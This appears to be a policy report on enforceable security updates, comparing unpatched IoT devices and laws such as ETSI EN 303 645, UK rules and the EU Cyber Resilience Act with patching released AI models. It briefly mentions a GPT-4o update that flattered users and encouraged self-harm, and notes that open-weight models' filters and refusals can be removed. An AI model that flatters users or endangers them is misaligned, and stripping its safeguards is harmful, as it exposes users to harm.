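# Enforceable security updates for released AI models, and what the record of unpatched IoT devices shows

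## What is a security update policy, and why compare devices with AI models?

A security update policy sets out when a product's maker must provide users with a fix for a security flaw, how quickly it must do so, how long the duty lasts, and who takes over if the maker can no longer deliver. The need for such policies became pressing with the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of everyday objects with a network connection, such as light bulbs, cameras and electricity meters. These devices can stay in use for years or decades, and many have spent much of that time with flaws that nobody had a duty to repair. AI models raise a similar problem because a company may discover a weakness in a model after releasing it. Its options then depend largely on where the copies of the model are running.

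### Basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a system that a malicious actor could exploit. A patch is a change to software already in use that corrects such a flaw. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "patching" more broadly to include changes that repair ordinary faults or add features.

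A patch usually alters an application or the operating system on a laptop, but on a light bulb or camera it alters the firmware, the built-in software that makes the device work. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, explains in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (2021) that a firmware file contains code, configuration data and sometimes the entire file system, often in one compressed archive. To correct a single fault, a vendor may therefore replace nearly everything on the device, although it can also send only the differences between the old and new versions.

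The nearest counterpart in an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that largely determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A fine-tune is a new model made by training an existing one further on new data, for instance to adapt it to legal drafting or to a language with few speakers. The original developer does not have to be involved or even know about it.

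Developers also add safety layers, including training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. A filter is a separate program, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone with access to a downloaded model can trivially disable it. Refusal training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, so removing it requires further training or altering the model in some other way. A fix for an AI system may therefore be new weights, a new filter or a new system prompt, and each of these has to reach the copies in use.

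### Mechanism and policy

An update mechanism is the technical means of delivering, checking and installing a new version. An update policy is the rule for when somebody must use that mechanism. A camera may be able to receive new firmware over the air even though its vendor never sends any. Vendors also sometimes promise fixes for devices that have no practical way to receive them.

Morgner and Benenson (2018) drew this distinction in *Exploring Security Economics in IoT Standardization Efforts*, after studying why security had turned out weak in ZigBee, a wireless standard that many smart-home products use. In one of their examples, ZigBee lighting products shared a secret master key, which protected a network's own key while it travelled by radio to a newly added bulb or switch. Manufacturers kept the master key secret under a non-disclosure agreement, but it leaked on Twitter in March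 2015. The ZigBee Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, published ZigBee 3.0 the following year. The new version kept the affected way of joining a network as an optional feature and did not replace the leaked key.

Most IoT standardisation efforts of the time considered update mechanisms, the two researchers observed, while the standards bodies usually defined no policy. They give no count of standards behind that "usually". Their own definition of a policy has three parts:

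- the circumstances in which a product needs an update;
- the time within which the update must come;
- the party who takes responsibility if the vendor can no longer deliver updates.

Vendors have little commercial reason to adopt such a policy. Morgner and Benenson argue that shoppers cannot tell a secure bulb from an insecure one and so will not pay extra for security. Manufacturers profit from new features and from reaching the market first, while updating an old product costs money and brings in no revenue. Researchers had published flaws in connected lighting almost since the first products appeared, but in Morgner and Benenson's judgement, none of those disclosures did real damage to the technology's appeal or to its vendors.

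Morgner and Benenson conclude that the motive to provide updates has to come from outside the company. They raise the possibility of refusing to certify a manufacturer's new products if it has neglected updates for its old ones. They want an independent enforcer rather than the standards body, which has an interest in getting products to market quickly. At the ZigBee Alliance, only top-tier members, who paid $55,000 a year, could give new specifications final approval.

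They argue for this proposal from one case and from economic theory, and did not test it. The threat of withholding certification works only on companies that still have new products to sell, so it has no effect on those that have gone bankrupt or left the market. The third part of their definition covers that situation and is probably the hardest to write.

### Five steps from flaw to protected device

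A security update policy has to cover several steps, and a fix can fail at any of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a US organisation that has coordinated vulnerability disclosure since 1988. *Why We Wrote This Guide*, part of its disclosure handbook, lists the main steps as finding a vulnerability, patching it, distributing the patch and deploying it. Souppaya and Scarfone add a fifth step, a check at the end.

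1. **Someone finds the flaw.** The maker also has to hear of it, and CERT/CC often meets vendors who are not prepared to receive reports from outsiders.
2. **Someone makes a fix.** This can take days, weeks or months. If the vendor has stopped supporting the product, the fix never comes.
3. **The fix reaches the device.** It may travel over a network or on removable media. The recipient should confirm that it is authentic, because an attacker could have tampered with it on the way.
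4. **The operator, or an automatic process, installs it.** The operator is the person or organisation that runs the device. Organisations often wait at this point, to test the patch first or to find an hour when the system can go offline.
5. **Someone verifies the installation.** Some patches take effect only after a restart. Others take effect and later vanish, when a user uninstalls them, restores an old backup or resets the device to its factory state.

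The losses compound at each step of the chain. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 devices have a known flaw. Fixes exist for 90% of the devices, reach 80% of those, and are installed on 60% of the devices they reach.

| Step | Share that passes | Devices remaining | Devices lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix exists | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| The fix arrives | 80% of 900 | 720 | 180 |
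| Installation succeeds | 60% of 720 | 432 | 288 |

The protected share is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.432, or about 43%. More than half the fleet remains open to attack, even though no single figure in the example looks disastrous. A vendor that counted only the fixes it had made could truthfully report 90%, and without the fifth step nobody would know the real figure was 43%.

The three groups of unprotected devices need different remedies. Requiring the vendor to make fixes would help the first 100, but even full compliance would raise protection only to 48%. Delivering every available fix, with no other change, would raise it to 54%. Installing every delivered fix would raise it to 72%, but that depends on automatic installation or on the operator, who may have no obligation to act. A policy that only requires the vendor to publish patches therefore leaves most of this gap in place.

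### Who holds the update channel

Delivering and installing an update both depend on the update channel, the working connection through which someone can change a copy already in use. Whoever controls the channel can patch that copy. Four cases differ mainly in who controls it. Two of them are on devices, and two involve no particular device.

A hosted model runs on servers that its provider or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it over a network, so the provider controls the channel for updates. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After outside evaluation found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Users had nothing to install, because one change on the provider's side both delivered and installed the fix. Souppaya and Scarfone see the same advantage in hosted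 software generally, since a customer who replaces installed programs with a hosted service transfers part of the risk to a provider who handles patching. Control of the channel enables the provider to patch but doesn't by itself create a duty to do so.

Some vendors keep updating models that run on users' own devices. Phi Silica is a small language model that Microsoft supplies for certain Windows computers. According to Microsoft's *KB5090934* (2026), the notice for the April 2026 version, the update downloads and installs automatically through Windows Update, and the user can confirm its presence in the update history. The computer must already have the latest cumulative Windows update, so one that is behind on Windows updates won't get the new model either. Android phones update Google's Gemini Nano model in a similar way. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the phone downloads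 a new version in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days, so that it can switch back immediately if the new one fails. Both mechanisms are good, but neither company commits in these documents to a deadline for fixes or to a support period, the time during which a vendor undertakes to supply security updates.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Once it is released, the developer can no longer update the copies people have downloaded, and each person who holds a copy decides whether to update it. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not reverse. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss model card* that if determined attackers retrain the released models to get around their refusals, the company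 cannot add safeguards afterwards or "revoke access". Sites that distribute models can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but this does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish an improved version but cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it.

The last case is the abandoned device, whose vendor has ended support or gone out of business. Its network connection may still work, but no one is left to send a fix. Sometimes the device was hard to update from the start. In *IoT and CVD*, CERT/CC recalls wireless-capable equipment inside larger systems that operators could patch only in rare service windows, and it calls devices that need physical contact for an update especially problematic. The owner of an abandoned device can still isolate it from the network, disable the vulnerable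 feature, or take the device out of service. Souppaya and Scarfone count all of these as legitimate responses to risk, but only a patch or a newer version removes the flaw completely without losing functionality.

The original maker no longer changes the copy of a downloaded model or the software on an abandoned device, but the operators of the two have different options. Someone running an open-weight model can, with the skill and inclination, fetch a newer version, train the model further or put a filter in front of it. The owner of an abandoned camera usually has neither the source code nor the tools to write new firmware. A product can also move from one case to another. A phone with a regularly updated model on it becomes an abandoned device once the vendor's support ends, and the model stops receiving updates too.

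### How CERT/CC compares AI with IoT

CERT/CC has directly compared IoT devices with AI systems. In 2014 and 2015, it studied how people find, analyse and respond to vulnerabilities in IoT devices, and listed difficulties that seemed to set these devices apart from ordinary computers. It later recognised that many of these difficulties also applied to AI and revised the list under the title *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*. The comparison is based on experience with cases and includes no measurements. It also covers AI and machine learning broadly, including systems much simpler than today's large language models.

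CERT/CC describes updating as a less severe problem for AI than for IoT devices. It says many IoT devices either cannot be updated or take significant effort to update, which it calls perhaps the most significant design flaw found in them so far. Developers can design AI systems to be updated, but CERT/CC is concerned about their dependence on other people's components, such as a specific version of a software library or a third-party model. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may be unable to fix that model, and moving to a newer version may disrupt the rest of the product. The company may also be unable to inspect the model. CERT/CC compares models delivered as opaque objects to the precompiled drivers that IoT makers build into their firmware without seeing the source code.

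Speed of repair varies just as much. CERT/CC observes that vendors can often get a fix to most customers quickly when software is hosted or comes from an app store. Conventional software takes longer because the customer has to act. Many IoT devices are the slowest to fix, because they may need new firmware or even physical replacement. A hosted AI model can usually be fixed quickly, but a downloaded one is closer to conventional software whose customers may never hear that a new version exists.

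Two further difficulties have no close parallel in the IoT entries. CERT/CC reports that in its conversations with AI developers, it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean or who should do it. CERT/CC once issued a notice about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, whose developers had trained them by gradient descent, the standard method of gradually adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors. An attacker can make any such classifier sort an input wrongly by changing the input slightly. The method's inventors could publish another paper, but that would not fix any system in use. The developers of the affected products were the more natural people to approach, but CERT/CC had no ready way to identify them, or even to tell which products contained such a model. It concluded that the usual assumption in vulnerability handling, that a product's vendor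 is best placed to fix it, may not suit at least some AI flaws. The question of who is responsible can be hard from the day such a flaw is discovered, whereas with a light bulb it usually becomes hard only after the vendor has gone.

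## What did IoT standards and laws require of updates, and what did they leave optional?

Companies that sell IoT devices also write many of the standards those devices follow. Morgner and Benenson studied how this worked for ZigBee Light Link, the ZigBee specification for home lighting. The ZigBee Alliance had more than 400 member companies in three tiers. Members who paid $4,000 a year could read the finished specifications, and those who paid $9,900 could join working groups and propose new specifications. Only the top tier made the final decisions. Work on Light Link began in 2010. Philips, Osram, General Electric and others contributed, and Philips supplied touchlink, its own method for adding a bulb to a network. Morgner and Benenson found no academic institution among the contributors to the ZigBee specifications they checked.

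### Why ZigBee put speed before security

A new standard succeeds when other manufacturers build compatible products, such as dimmer switches, and each added security measure makes that harder. Morgner and Benenson argue that companies therefore spend their limited money on features and compatibility first. The ZigBee Alliance already had a stronger design for offices, ZigBee Building Automation, in which a dedicated device called a Trust Center manages the keys. The home standard dropped the Trust Center to simplify set-up and relied on master keys shared among manufacturers. At the time of the study, nobody had released a product that used the stronger standard.

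Touchlink, which let a simple remote control add a bulb to a network, had another weakness. It used a type of radio message borrowed from ZigBee's smart-meter specification, which described such messages as meant for "limited, insecure, and possibly anonymous exchange of information", such as sending electricity prices to a display on a refrigerator magnet. Light Link used them to send the network key, and relied on signal strength to ensure that the two devices were close together. In earlier tests, Morgner, Benenson and their colleagues made certified bulbs blink for hours without any key. Also without a key, they permanently cut bulbs off from the owner's network by moving them to another radio channel. With the leaked master key, an eavesdropper could also read the network key and take full control.

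ZigBee 3.0 fixed some of these problems. The method of joining a network without touchlink now works only for a short time after someone presses a button on the product, which largely contains the known attacks on that method. ZigBee 3.0 adjusted touchlink slightly but kept the leaked key. A new key would presumably have stopped new products from using touchlink with older ones, so the Alliance may have kept the old key for compatibility, although the study does not give the Alliance's reason.

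Vendors could act quickly when they wanted to. In December 2015, an update to the app for Philips's Hue lighting locked out bulbs from Osram, General Electric and other makers outside Philips's certification programme. Customers protested, and Philips reversed the change within days with an unscheduled update.

Morgner and Benenson objected to letting a standards body enforce update policies because its members want products on the market quickly. The same objection applies to certification. Vendors tend to choose lenient testing laboratories, so strict ones risk losing customers, and somebody has to supervise the laboratories. If the standards body did so, it would have to enforce testing that causes delays its own members want to avoid. Morgner and Benenson expected manufacturers' incentives to change only if customers began to sue or governments made security a condition of sale.

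### What ETSI's standard requires

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) wrote a broader standard, EN 303 645, which covers consumer devices from baby monitors to refrigerators, whatever radio technology they use. The current edition is *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (September 2024). In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A manufacturer that departs from a recommendation has to record a justification but does not have to publish it. The standard is voluntary, and its requirements bind a company only where a law, contract or certification scheme adopts them. ETSI reported in 2021 that Finland and Singapore had built labelling or certification schemes on it.

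Clause 5.3, "Keep software updated", contains the rules on updates. ETSI (2024) published the third version of the clause in technical specification TS 103 645 in January 2024, eight months before the current edition of the European standard came out.

| Provision | Force | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3-1 | should | All software components are securely updateable, except those that must stay fixed for security reasons |
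| 5.3-2 | shall | The device has a secure update mechanism, unless a resource constraint arising from its use prevents this |
| 5.3-3 | shall | Updates are simple for the user to apply |
| 5.3-4A, 4B | should | One update mechanism can run automatically, and the device activates it during set-up if the user consents |
| 5.3-5 | should | The device or a connected service checks for security updates after set-up |
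| 5.3-6A, 6B | should | The user can switch off automatic updates and notifications, and can postpone installation |
| 5.3-7 | shall | Best-practice cryptography protects the update mechanism |
| 5.3-8 | shall | Security updates are timely |
| 5.3-9 | should | The device verifies that updates are authentic and intact |
| 5.3-10 | shall | The device verifies every update that arrives over a network |
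| 5.3-11, 12 | should | The user learns that an update is necessary, what risk it addresses and whether it will interrupt the device |
| 5.3-13 | shall | The manufacturer publishes the support period |
| 5.3-14 | should | If a device cannot receive updates, the manufacturer publishes the reason and the arrangements for replacing hardware |
| 5.3-15A, 15B | should | The owner can isolate such a device from the network, and its hardware is replaceable |
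| 5.3-16 | shall | The user can identify the model |

Seven of these 19 provisions are requirements. The first two provisions look alike, but only one is a requirement. A device must have an update mechanism, but the mechanism does not have to cover every component. ETSI gives the example of a device with several microcontrollers, some of which may not be updateable.

The exemption in 5.3-2 has become narrower. The 2020 edition, as reproduced in StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645 v2.1.1 (2020-06)*, exempted any "constrained device", meaning one whose intended use places physical limits on how it can process, communicate or store data, or interact with its user. The newer text applies "unless the device has a resource constraint determined by the use case" that rules out an update mechanism. A note adds that the constraint cannot "solely be justified by potential economic reasons". A battery-powered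 sensor that sends occasional readings over a long period might qualify, while a camera whose maker simply chose a cheaper chip should not. Because of the word "solely", a maker who can cite battery life as well as cost could still claim the exemption, and the standard does not appoint anyone to check.

ETSI's full rule on speed is "Security updates shall be timely." ETSI explains that what counts as timely depends on the flaw, the fix and how easily the manufacturer can reach the device, and that critical flaws deserve "appropriate priority". The only number of days is in the neighbouring clause on vulnerability reports, where ETSI observes that companies conventionally complete the process for software, including releasing a patch, within 90 days. That remark accompanies a recommendation, so a manufacturer who takes 200 days has not clearly broken any rule.

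Provisions 5.3-3 to 5.3-12 also apply only to devices that have an update mechanism. A device exempt under 5.3-2 is therefore also exempt from the requirement that updates be timely. Its maker is subject only to recommendations about isolating and replacing it.

Provision 5.3-13 requires the manufacturer to publish the minimum period during which it will provide security updates. The standard does not set a length, so a very short period would comply. Even during that period, provision 5.2-3 only recommends that the manufacturer monitor its products for new vulnerabilities and correct them.

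The 2024 edition of ETSI's standard recommends less than the 2020 edition in one respect. The 2020 edition recommended that devices check for updates after set-up "and then periodically", and that any automatic updates be on by default. The 2024 edition recommends only the check after set-up, and calls for the user's consent before automatic updates begin. ETSI justifies giving users this control on the grounds that they own the device, and says they may have good reasons, including security reasons, to refuse an update. It also warns that users may keep deferring an update that is difficult to apply.

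Responsibility for updates can be hard to place when a device contains other companies' software. In *ETSI 303-645*, the Zephyr Project assesses its open-source operating system for small devices against the older edition of the standard. It reports that the system supports a secure update mechanism, but for simple, automatic and timely updates it enters "N/A", its label for provisions that do not apply or are the product maker's responsibility. This is sensible, since an operating-system project cannot push firmware to other companies' products. But it leaves the most important duty to the company that assembles the product, which may have little control over when its suppliers produce fixes. ETSI says such dependence is no reason to withhold updates.

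ETSI expects future revisions to turn some of the present recommendations into requirements.

### The American baselines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published voluntary baselines. IR 8259A (2020) lists software updates as one of six core technical capabilities for IoT devices. Only authorised parties should be able to change the software, through a secure mechanism that they can configure. Its companion, IR 8259B (2021), covers the manufacturer's supporting activities, such as documentation, receiving reports from outsiders and informing customers.

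IR 8425 (2022) adapts both for consumer products and treats the phone app and online service that come with a device as parts of the product. Every component should be able to receive, verify and apply updates, and the product should either install them automatically or consistently notify the customer about them. NIST thus pays more attention than ETSI to whether updates are installed across the whole product, but it is no more exact about time. Under the baselines, manufacturers should tell customers about support and when it ends, but there is no minimum support period or number of days for a fix.

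### Would buyers reward longer support?

If updates are optional, a manufacturer will pay for them only when customers reward it for doing so. Shoppers who cannot judge security will not reward it. Economists call this problem a "market for lemons", after the used-car trade, where sellers have little reason to offer good cars if buyers cannot recognise them. Sometimes even the manufacturer cannot judge its product's security, because it bought the software from a supplier.

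Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Security Update Labels*, proposed giving buyers something they could compare. A mandatory label would show two promises:

- the availability period, which is the date until which the manufacturer guarantees security updates, such as "12/2024";
- the provisioning time, which is the longest a customer would wait for a patch after someone reports a flaw, such as "30 days".

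A manufacturer unwilling to promise updates would have to print "no security updates guaranteed" or similar words. The researchers rejected labels that rate how secure a product is because, unlike a date, these require outside testing, which is slow and may lead vendors to choose lenient laboratories. If the manufacturer missed its own deadline or supplied a patch that did not work, the customer would have a right to compensation.

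To find out whether shoppers would care, the team ran a conjoint analysis with more than 1,400 participants. In this method, each person sees several small sets of invented products that differ in a few attributes, picks the one they would buy from each set, and may refuse them all. Nobody has to say how much they value security. The researchers infer this from the choices, by estimating how much each attribute level adds to a product's appeal, or utility. The usual measure of an attribute's relative importance is

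importance of an attribute = (its highest utility − its lowest utility) ÷ (the sum of that difference over all attributes)

In an example with invented numbers, moving from the worst to the best update guarantee adds 3 points of utility, moving from the highest to the lowest price adds 1.5, and the other attributes together add 5.5, for a total of 10. The importance of the update guarantee is then 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, and that of price is 15%.

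The study compared a product that people perceive as a high security risk with one they perceive as a low risk. The availability period was the most important attribute tested for both products. Its importance was 31% for the high-risk product, at least twice that of any other attribute, and 20% for the low-risk product. The paper's abstract gives a wider range for the effect, from 8% to 35% depending on perceived risk, and a range of 7% to 25% for provisioning time. Participants preferred waiting 10 days to waiting 30, and they particularly disliked long waits for the high-risk product. Demographic differences mattered little.

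Morgner and colleagues cite a study by Emami-Naeini and others, who interviewed 24 people and surveyed 200. Respondents said security and privacy would matter when they bought a home camera or a smart thermostat, but not a smart toothbrush. The two studies used different methods, so their agreement makes the influence of perceived risk more believable. The findings also suggest that labels would put the least pressure on makers of products that seem harmless, although an attacker can use a hijacked toothbrush or light bulb against other people's systems.

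The percentages describe choices among imaginary products with the label in plain view, not what people would do in a shop, where they might never look at it. Relative importance also depends on the options offered, since a wider spread of dates would make the date seem more important. In an earlier German study of lifespan labels on electronic products, participants noticed the lifespan, but price and brand influenced their choices more. Morgner and colleagues acknowledge other ways their scheme might fail. Manufacturers could release poorly tested products and rely on patching them later, or shift their liability to offshore companies. People who choose a product for its updates may still neglect to install them.

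### Britain and Australia require a published date

British law adopted the first half of the label idea. Since 29 April 2024, the UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations (2023) have required manufacturers of most connectable consumer products to avoid easily guessable default passwords, tell the public how to report security problems, and publish a minimum support period. The period must have an end date, and manufacturers must publish it free of charge, in English that a reader without technical knowledge can understand. They may extend the period later but may not shorten it.

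The regulations set no minimum length for the update period and no deadline for an individual fix. They also require makers to publish the period only for hardware and software "capable of receiving security updates". Buyers could therefore find less information about products that cannot be updated, which are the ones that most need a warning.

The British regulations refer to the 2020 edition of ETSI's standard. A manufacturer can largely satisfy the British rule on publishing the support period by following provision 5.3-13 of that standard. A current label under a Japanese or Singaporean scheme also counts as compliance. The regulations do not adopt the ETSI provisions that require an update mechanism or timely updates.

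A manufacturer that sells on its own website must show the support period there as prominently as the main product information. This could help shoppers in the way Morgner and colleagues intended, but the rule covers only sites that the manufacturer controls, and many purchases happen elsewhere. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), mapped 416 brands and found 88% of them on third-party online marketplaces such as Amazon.

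The same study asked manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024, before the rules took effect, how they were preparing for the law. Companies said the requirements were generally straightforward, except for stating how long updates would last. Only 9 of the 33 manufacturers (27%) had done so for all their products, while 17 had met the password rule and 19 had published a contact for security reports. Another 13 planned to state a support period within a certain time, and most of the 33 expected to comply by the deadline.

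Manufacturers blamed complex global supply chains and small differences from the rules they expected in the European Union. The supply chain explanation is plausible, because a company can hardly promise five years of updates for a camera if the supplier of its main chip promises only two. It also shows that a duty to publish the date updates will end can force a company to ask its suppliers how long they will provide updates, a question it had previously avoided.

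The sample covered only 33 of the 394 manufacturers the researchers had identified. Some companies declined to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply, so the true figures may have been worse. When the researchers looked for public information from 70 companies, they could not establish for 34 of them whether the company had published anything relevant about support periods.

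The maximum penalties are heavy. DSIT puts them at £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 for each further day a breach continues. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law, and also handles dangerous toys, cosmetics and household appliances. The UK Government's guidance page for businesses, *Regulations*, promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach that takes account of how new the law is.

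The public record contains little sign of action over support periods. OPSS's list of enforcement actions from October 2025 onwards has headings for construction products and product safety but none for the security of connectable products. Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS delivery report 2025-2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the regulator's annual report, describes more than 14,000 resolved cases, most of which ended in advice, guidance or other help with compliance. Its examples include 103,000 tumble dryers that posed a fire risk, asbestos in play sand and faulty paperwork for toughened glass. It mentions connectable products only as an area where the regulator is expanding its work. OPSS may have privately persuaded some manufacturers to publish a date, but such cases would not deter other manufacturers, who are less likely to fear large fines if they have never seen one imposed.

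Australia's rules have a similar gap. In *Smart Device Security Rules Feedback*, Thomas told the Australian government that companies had to publish a support period but did not have to issue updates promptly, build a secure update mechanism, give users a practical way to install updates or supply them free of charge. He wrote that, under those rules, a manufacturer could design a product that nobody could update. According to ETSI's catalogue entry, Australia has also adopted ETSI's current standard word for word as a national standard, so any Australian company can choose to follow the missing provisions.

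### The European Union requires the updates themselves

The European Union (2024) went further with the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847. It covers "products with digital elements", both hardware and software, which can include some AI products. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities effectively throughout the support period, record the flaws they learn about, and update their risk assessment of the product. A manufacturer that fixes a flaw in someone else's component must share the relevant code or documentation with its maintainer. This requirement addresses part of the supply-chain problem that British manufacturers described.

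The support period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. *Support period*, an online guide to the Act, gives the minimum as five years unless the expected useful life is shorter, and notes that buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, name routers, modems and operating systems as products that people may use for longer and that therefore need longer support. The recitals also give a contact-tracing app for a pandemic as an example of a product that might need less. The manufacturer makes the initial estimate, which leaves it some room to choose a figure that suits it, although authorities can ask how it reached that figure.

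A software maker that has released a substantially modified new version may also stop fixing the old one, provided that users can move to the new version for free and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. This may cause little trouble for a phone app, but if a device lacks the memory to run the new version, the company would have to keep fixing the old one.

Annex I of the Act requires products to allow security updates. Where applicable, these must install automatically by default, and users must be able to opt out easily or postpone them. ETSI's 2024 text recommends asking for consent first, so a user who does nothing is more likely to receive the fix under the Act. The Act also requires manufacturers to correct vulnerabilities "without delay" and, where technically feasible, to send security fixes separately from new features. Updates are normally free. The Act sets no deadline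 in days for a fix, so a regulator and a manufacturer can disagree about how much delay a difficult flaw justifies.

Breaches of these requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but a fine has little effect on a manufacturer that no longer exists. A company that is closing must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it stops operating, but the Act does not appoint anyone to continue the updates. The last part of Morgner and Benenson's definition of an update policy covers who takes over from a failed vendor, which even the strictest of these laws does not specify.

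The Act's duties take effect in stages. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, the Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, and further parts began to apply on 11 June and 11 September 2026. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation. The main duties, including supplying updates, apply from 11 December 2027.

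The European Commission lists 27 July 2026 as the date of its first set of guidance on the Act. Earlier that month, it published a draft amendment that gave standards bodies two more months to write the technical standards manufacturers can use to show compliance. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*, the draft left the duties and dates in the Act itself unchanged. The extension therefore leaves manufacturers less time to adapt their products to the finished standards. One of these standards covers routers, modems and switches, and ETSI (2026) planned to publish it in the second half of the year.

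The Act largely exempts older devices. Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities in products already on the market, but the Act does not require them to supply updates for products sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies those products after that date. A manufacturer may therefore have to tell the authorities that attackers are breaking into an old camera without being required by the Act to fix it.

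## How many devices went unpatched, and was optional wording the cause?

While rules on updates were still mostly voluntary, researchers scanned the internet to see what software IoT devices were running. *A Large-scale Empirical Study on the Vulnerability of Deployed IoT Devices* covered 1,362,906 devices of six types over ten months. Of these, 385,060 (28.25%) had at least one "N-day" vulnerability, a publicly known flaw.

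The researchers found the devices through search engines such as Shodan and Censys, which index devices reachable from the public internet. Five such engines gave very different results, so the percentage depends partly on the choice of engine. These engines miss most devices behind home routers. Devices with a known flaw have also not necessarily been attacked through it. Only 2,669 of the vulnerable devices, less than 1%, may have belonged to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely.

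Frank Ebbers, of the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, measured the age of installed firmware instead. The institute's *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors* summarises his analysis of scans from October 2015 to November 2021. The scans covered 52 billion devices, presumably counting many of them more than once, and 175 million yielded usable information. At the end of 2021, the firmware was 689 days old in Germany and 930 days old across the European Union. Old firmware can still be the newest version the maker offers, so its age does not show whether the maker, the delivery of updates or the owner was at fault.

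### Fixes that vendors never made

The clearest evidence on missing fixes comes from *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 9,156 firmware files from eight brands of routers and cameras and tried to run each one in an emulator, which imitates the device on an ordinary computer. This worked for 3,569 files, covering 566 models. They then tried 54 published exploits, programs that take advantage of known flaws, on every file and compared the successful attacks with vendors' announcements and public vulnerability records.

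At least one exploit worked on some firmware version for 312 of the 566 models. Of the 467 successful combinations of model and exploit, 422 had never been publicly disclosed. The latest firmware for 181 models still had a flaw that was undisclosed for that model, so owners could install every available update and still be open to a published attack. The search engine ZoomEye found about 1.04 million devices of those 181 models online (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.24 million).

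The team checked 60 of the 422 combinations by hand and found 13 false positives, or about 22%, although the paper gives the rate as 18.3%. In nine of the 13, the exploit triggered a real flaw other than the one it targeted. The device count may therefore be somewhat too high, but it also omits devices that ZoomEye cannot detect.

A Netgear flaw, CVE-2017-6334, shows how router models get missed. Tay and colleagues combined their own tests with the original researcher's report and Netgear's notice, and counted 15 models that at least one of these sources identified as vulnerable.

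| What happened | Models |
|---|---|
| Netgear released a patch | 1 |
| Netgear confirmed the flaw but had ended support | 6 |
| The emulator tests found the flaw, but no disclosure mentioned the model | 5 |
| Netgear said the model was not vulnerable | 2 |
| Netgear said the model did not exist | 1 |

Even if Netgear was right about the last three, 12 models needed a patch and only one got it. For five of the other 11, no one had told the owners, and perhaps not even Netgear, that the model was affected, so the failure came before anyone decided whether to make a fix. A rule that requires vendors to fix known flaws would not cover those five unless it also required vendors to check their other models.

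Vendors did not always patch the flaws they knew about, either. Across all the exploits, they had publicly acknowledged 107 combinations of device model and flaw, and patched 54 of them. D-Link had published nothing about a flaw in its DIR-632 router three months after a researcher released details and a working attack. More than 150,000 of these routers were online.

### Fixes that stopped at a supplier

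When the developer of a shared component fixes a flaw, the device maker still has to build the fix into new firmware. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2022) found in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis* that third-party components in firmware were five years out of date on average.

*Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (Prakash, Xie and Huang, 2022) looked for the same delay inside homes. Volunteers installed a tool that recorded some of their network traffic between April 2019 and October 2021. A device's unencrypted requests to web servers often include a short text naming the software that made the request. The researchers used these texts to identify the versions of four common components, such as cURL, which transfers data over the internet.

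None of the IoT devices used the latest version of any of the four components. Half of all the devices seen, including ordinary computers, were at least 14 releases behind on cURL. The latest version would have removed a median of 11 known flaws. The updates that makers did send often contained an old version of the component, so an owner who installed every update promptly could still have had a vulnerable device.

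The sample included 23,837 devices in 4,562 homes, but only 359 appeared to be IoT devices. Version numbers can also mislead, because a maker may repair an old component without changing its number. Prakash and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether makers or users were slow. However, all 105 Samsung SmartThings devices used the same version of cURL, and that version stayed in use for more than 20 months. This suggests that the maker caused the delay, since owners' habits would probably have produced a mixture of versions.

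### Fixes that did not reach the device safely

Update delivery is harder to observe, because most devices encrypt their traffic. Bradley and Barrera (2022), in *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices*, searched recorded traffic from 55 kinds of device for words such as "firmware" and "upgrade". They could read some traffic from 35 of them and saw nine checking for updates. Devices often checked after a restart, and some checked as often as once an hour. The other devices may have checked over encrypted connections, so the count does not show how many lacked an update mechanism.

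The nine devices had no common design. A D-Link motion sensor, an Amcrest camera and a Wemo product fetched information about new firmware over unencrypted connections. Bradley and Barrera found no digital signature or other protection against tampering in the firmware files, so an attacker on the same network might be able to substitute a malicious version. The Apple TV also used unencrypted connections but checked digital signatures, which show whether a file comes from its maker.

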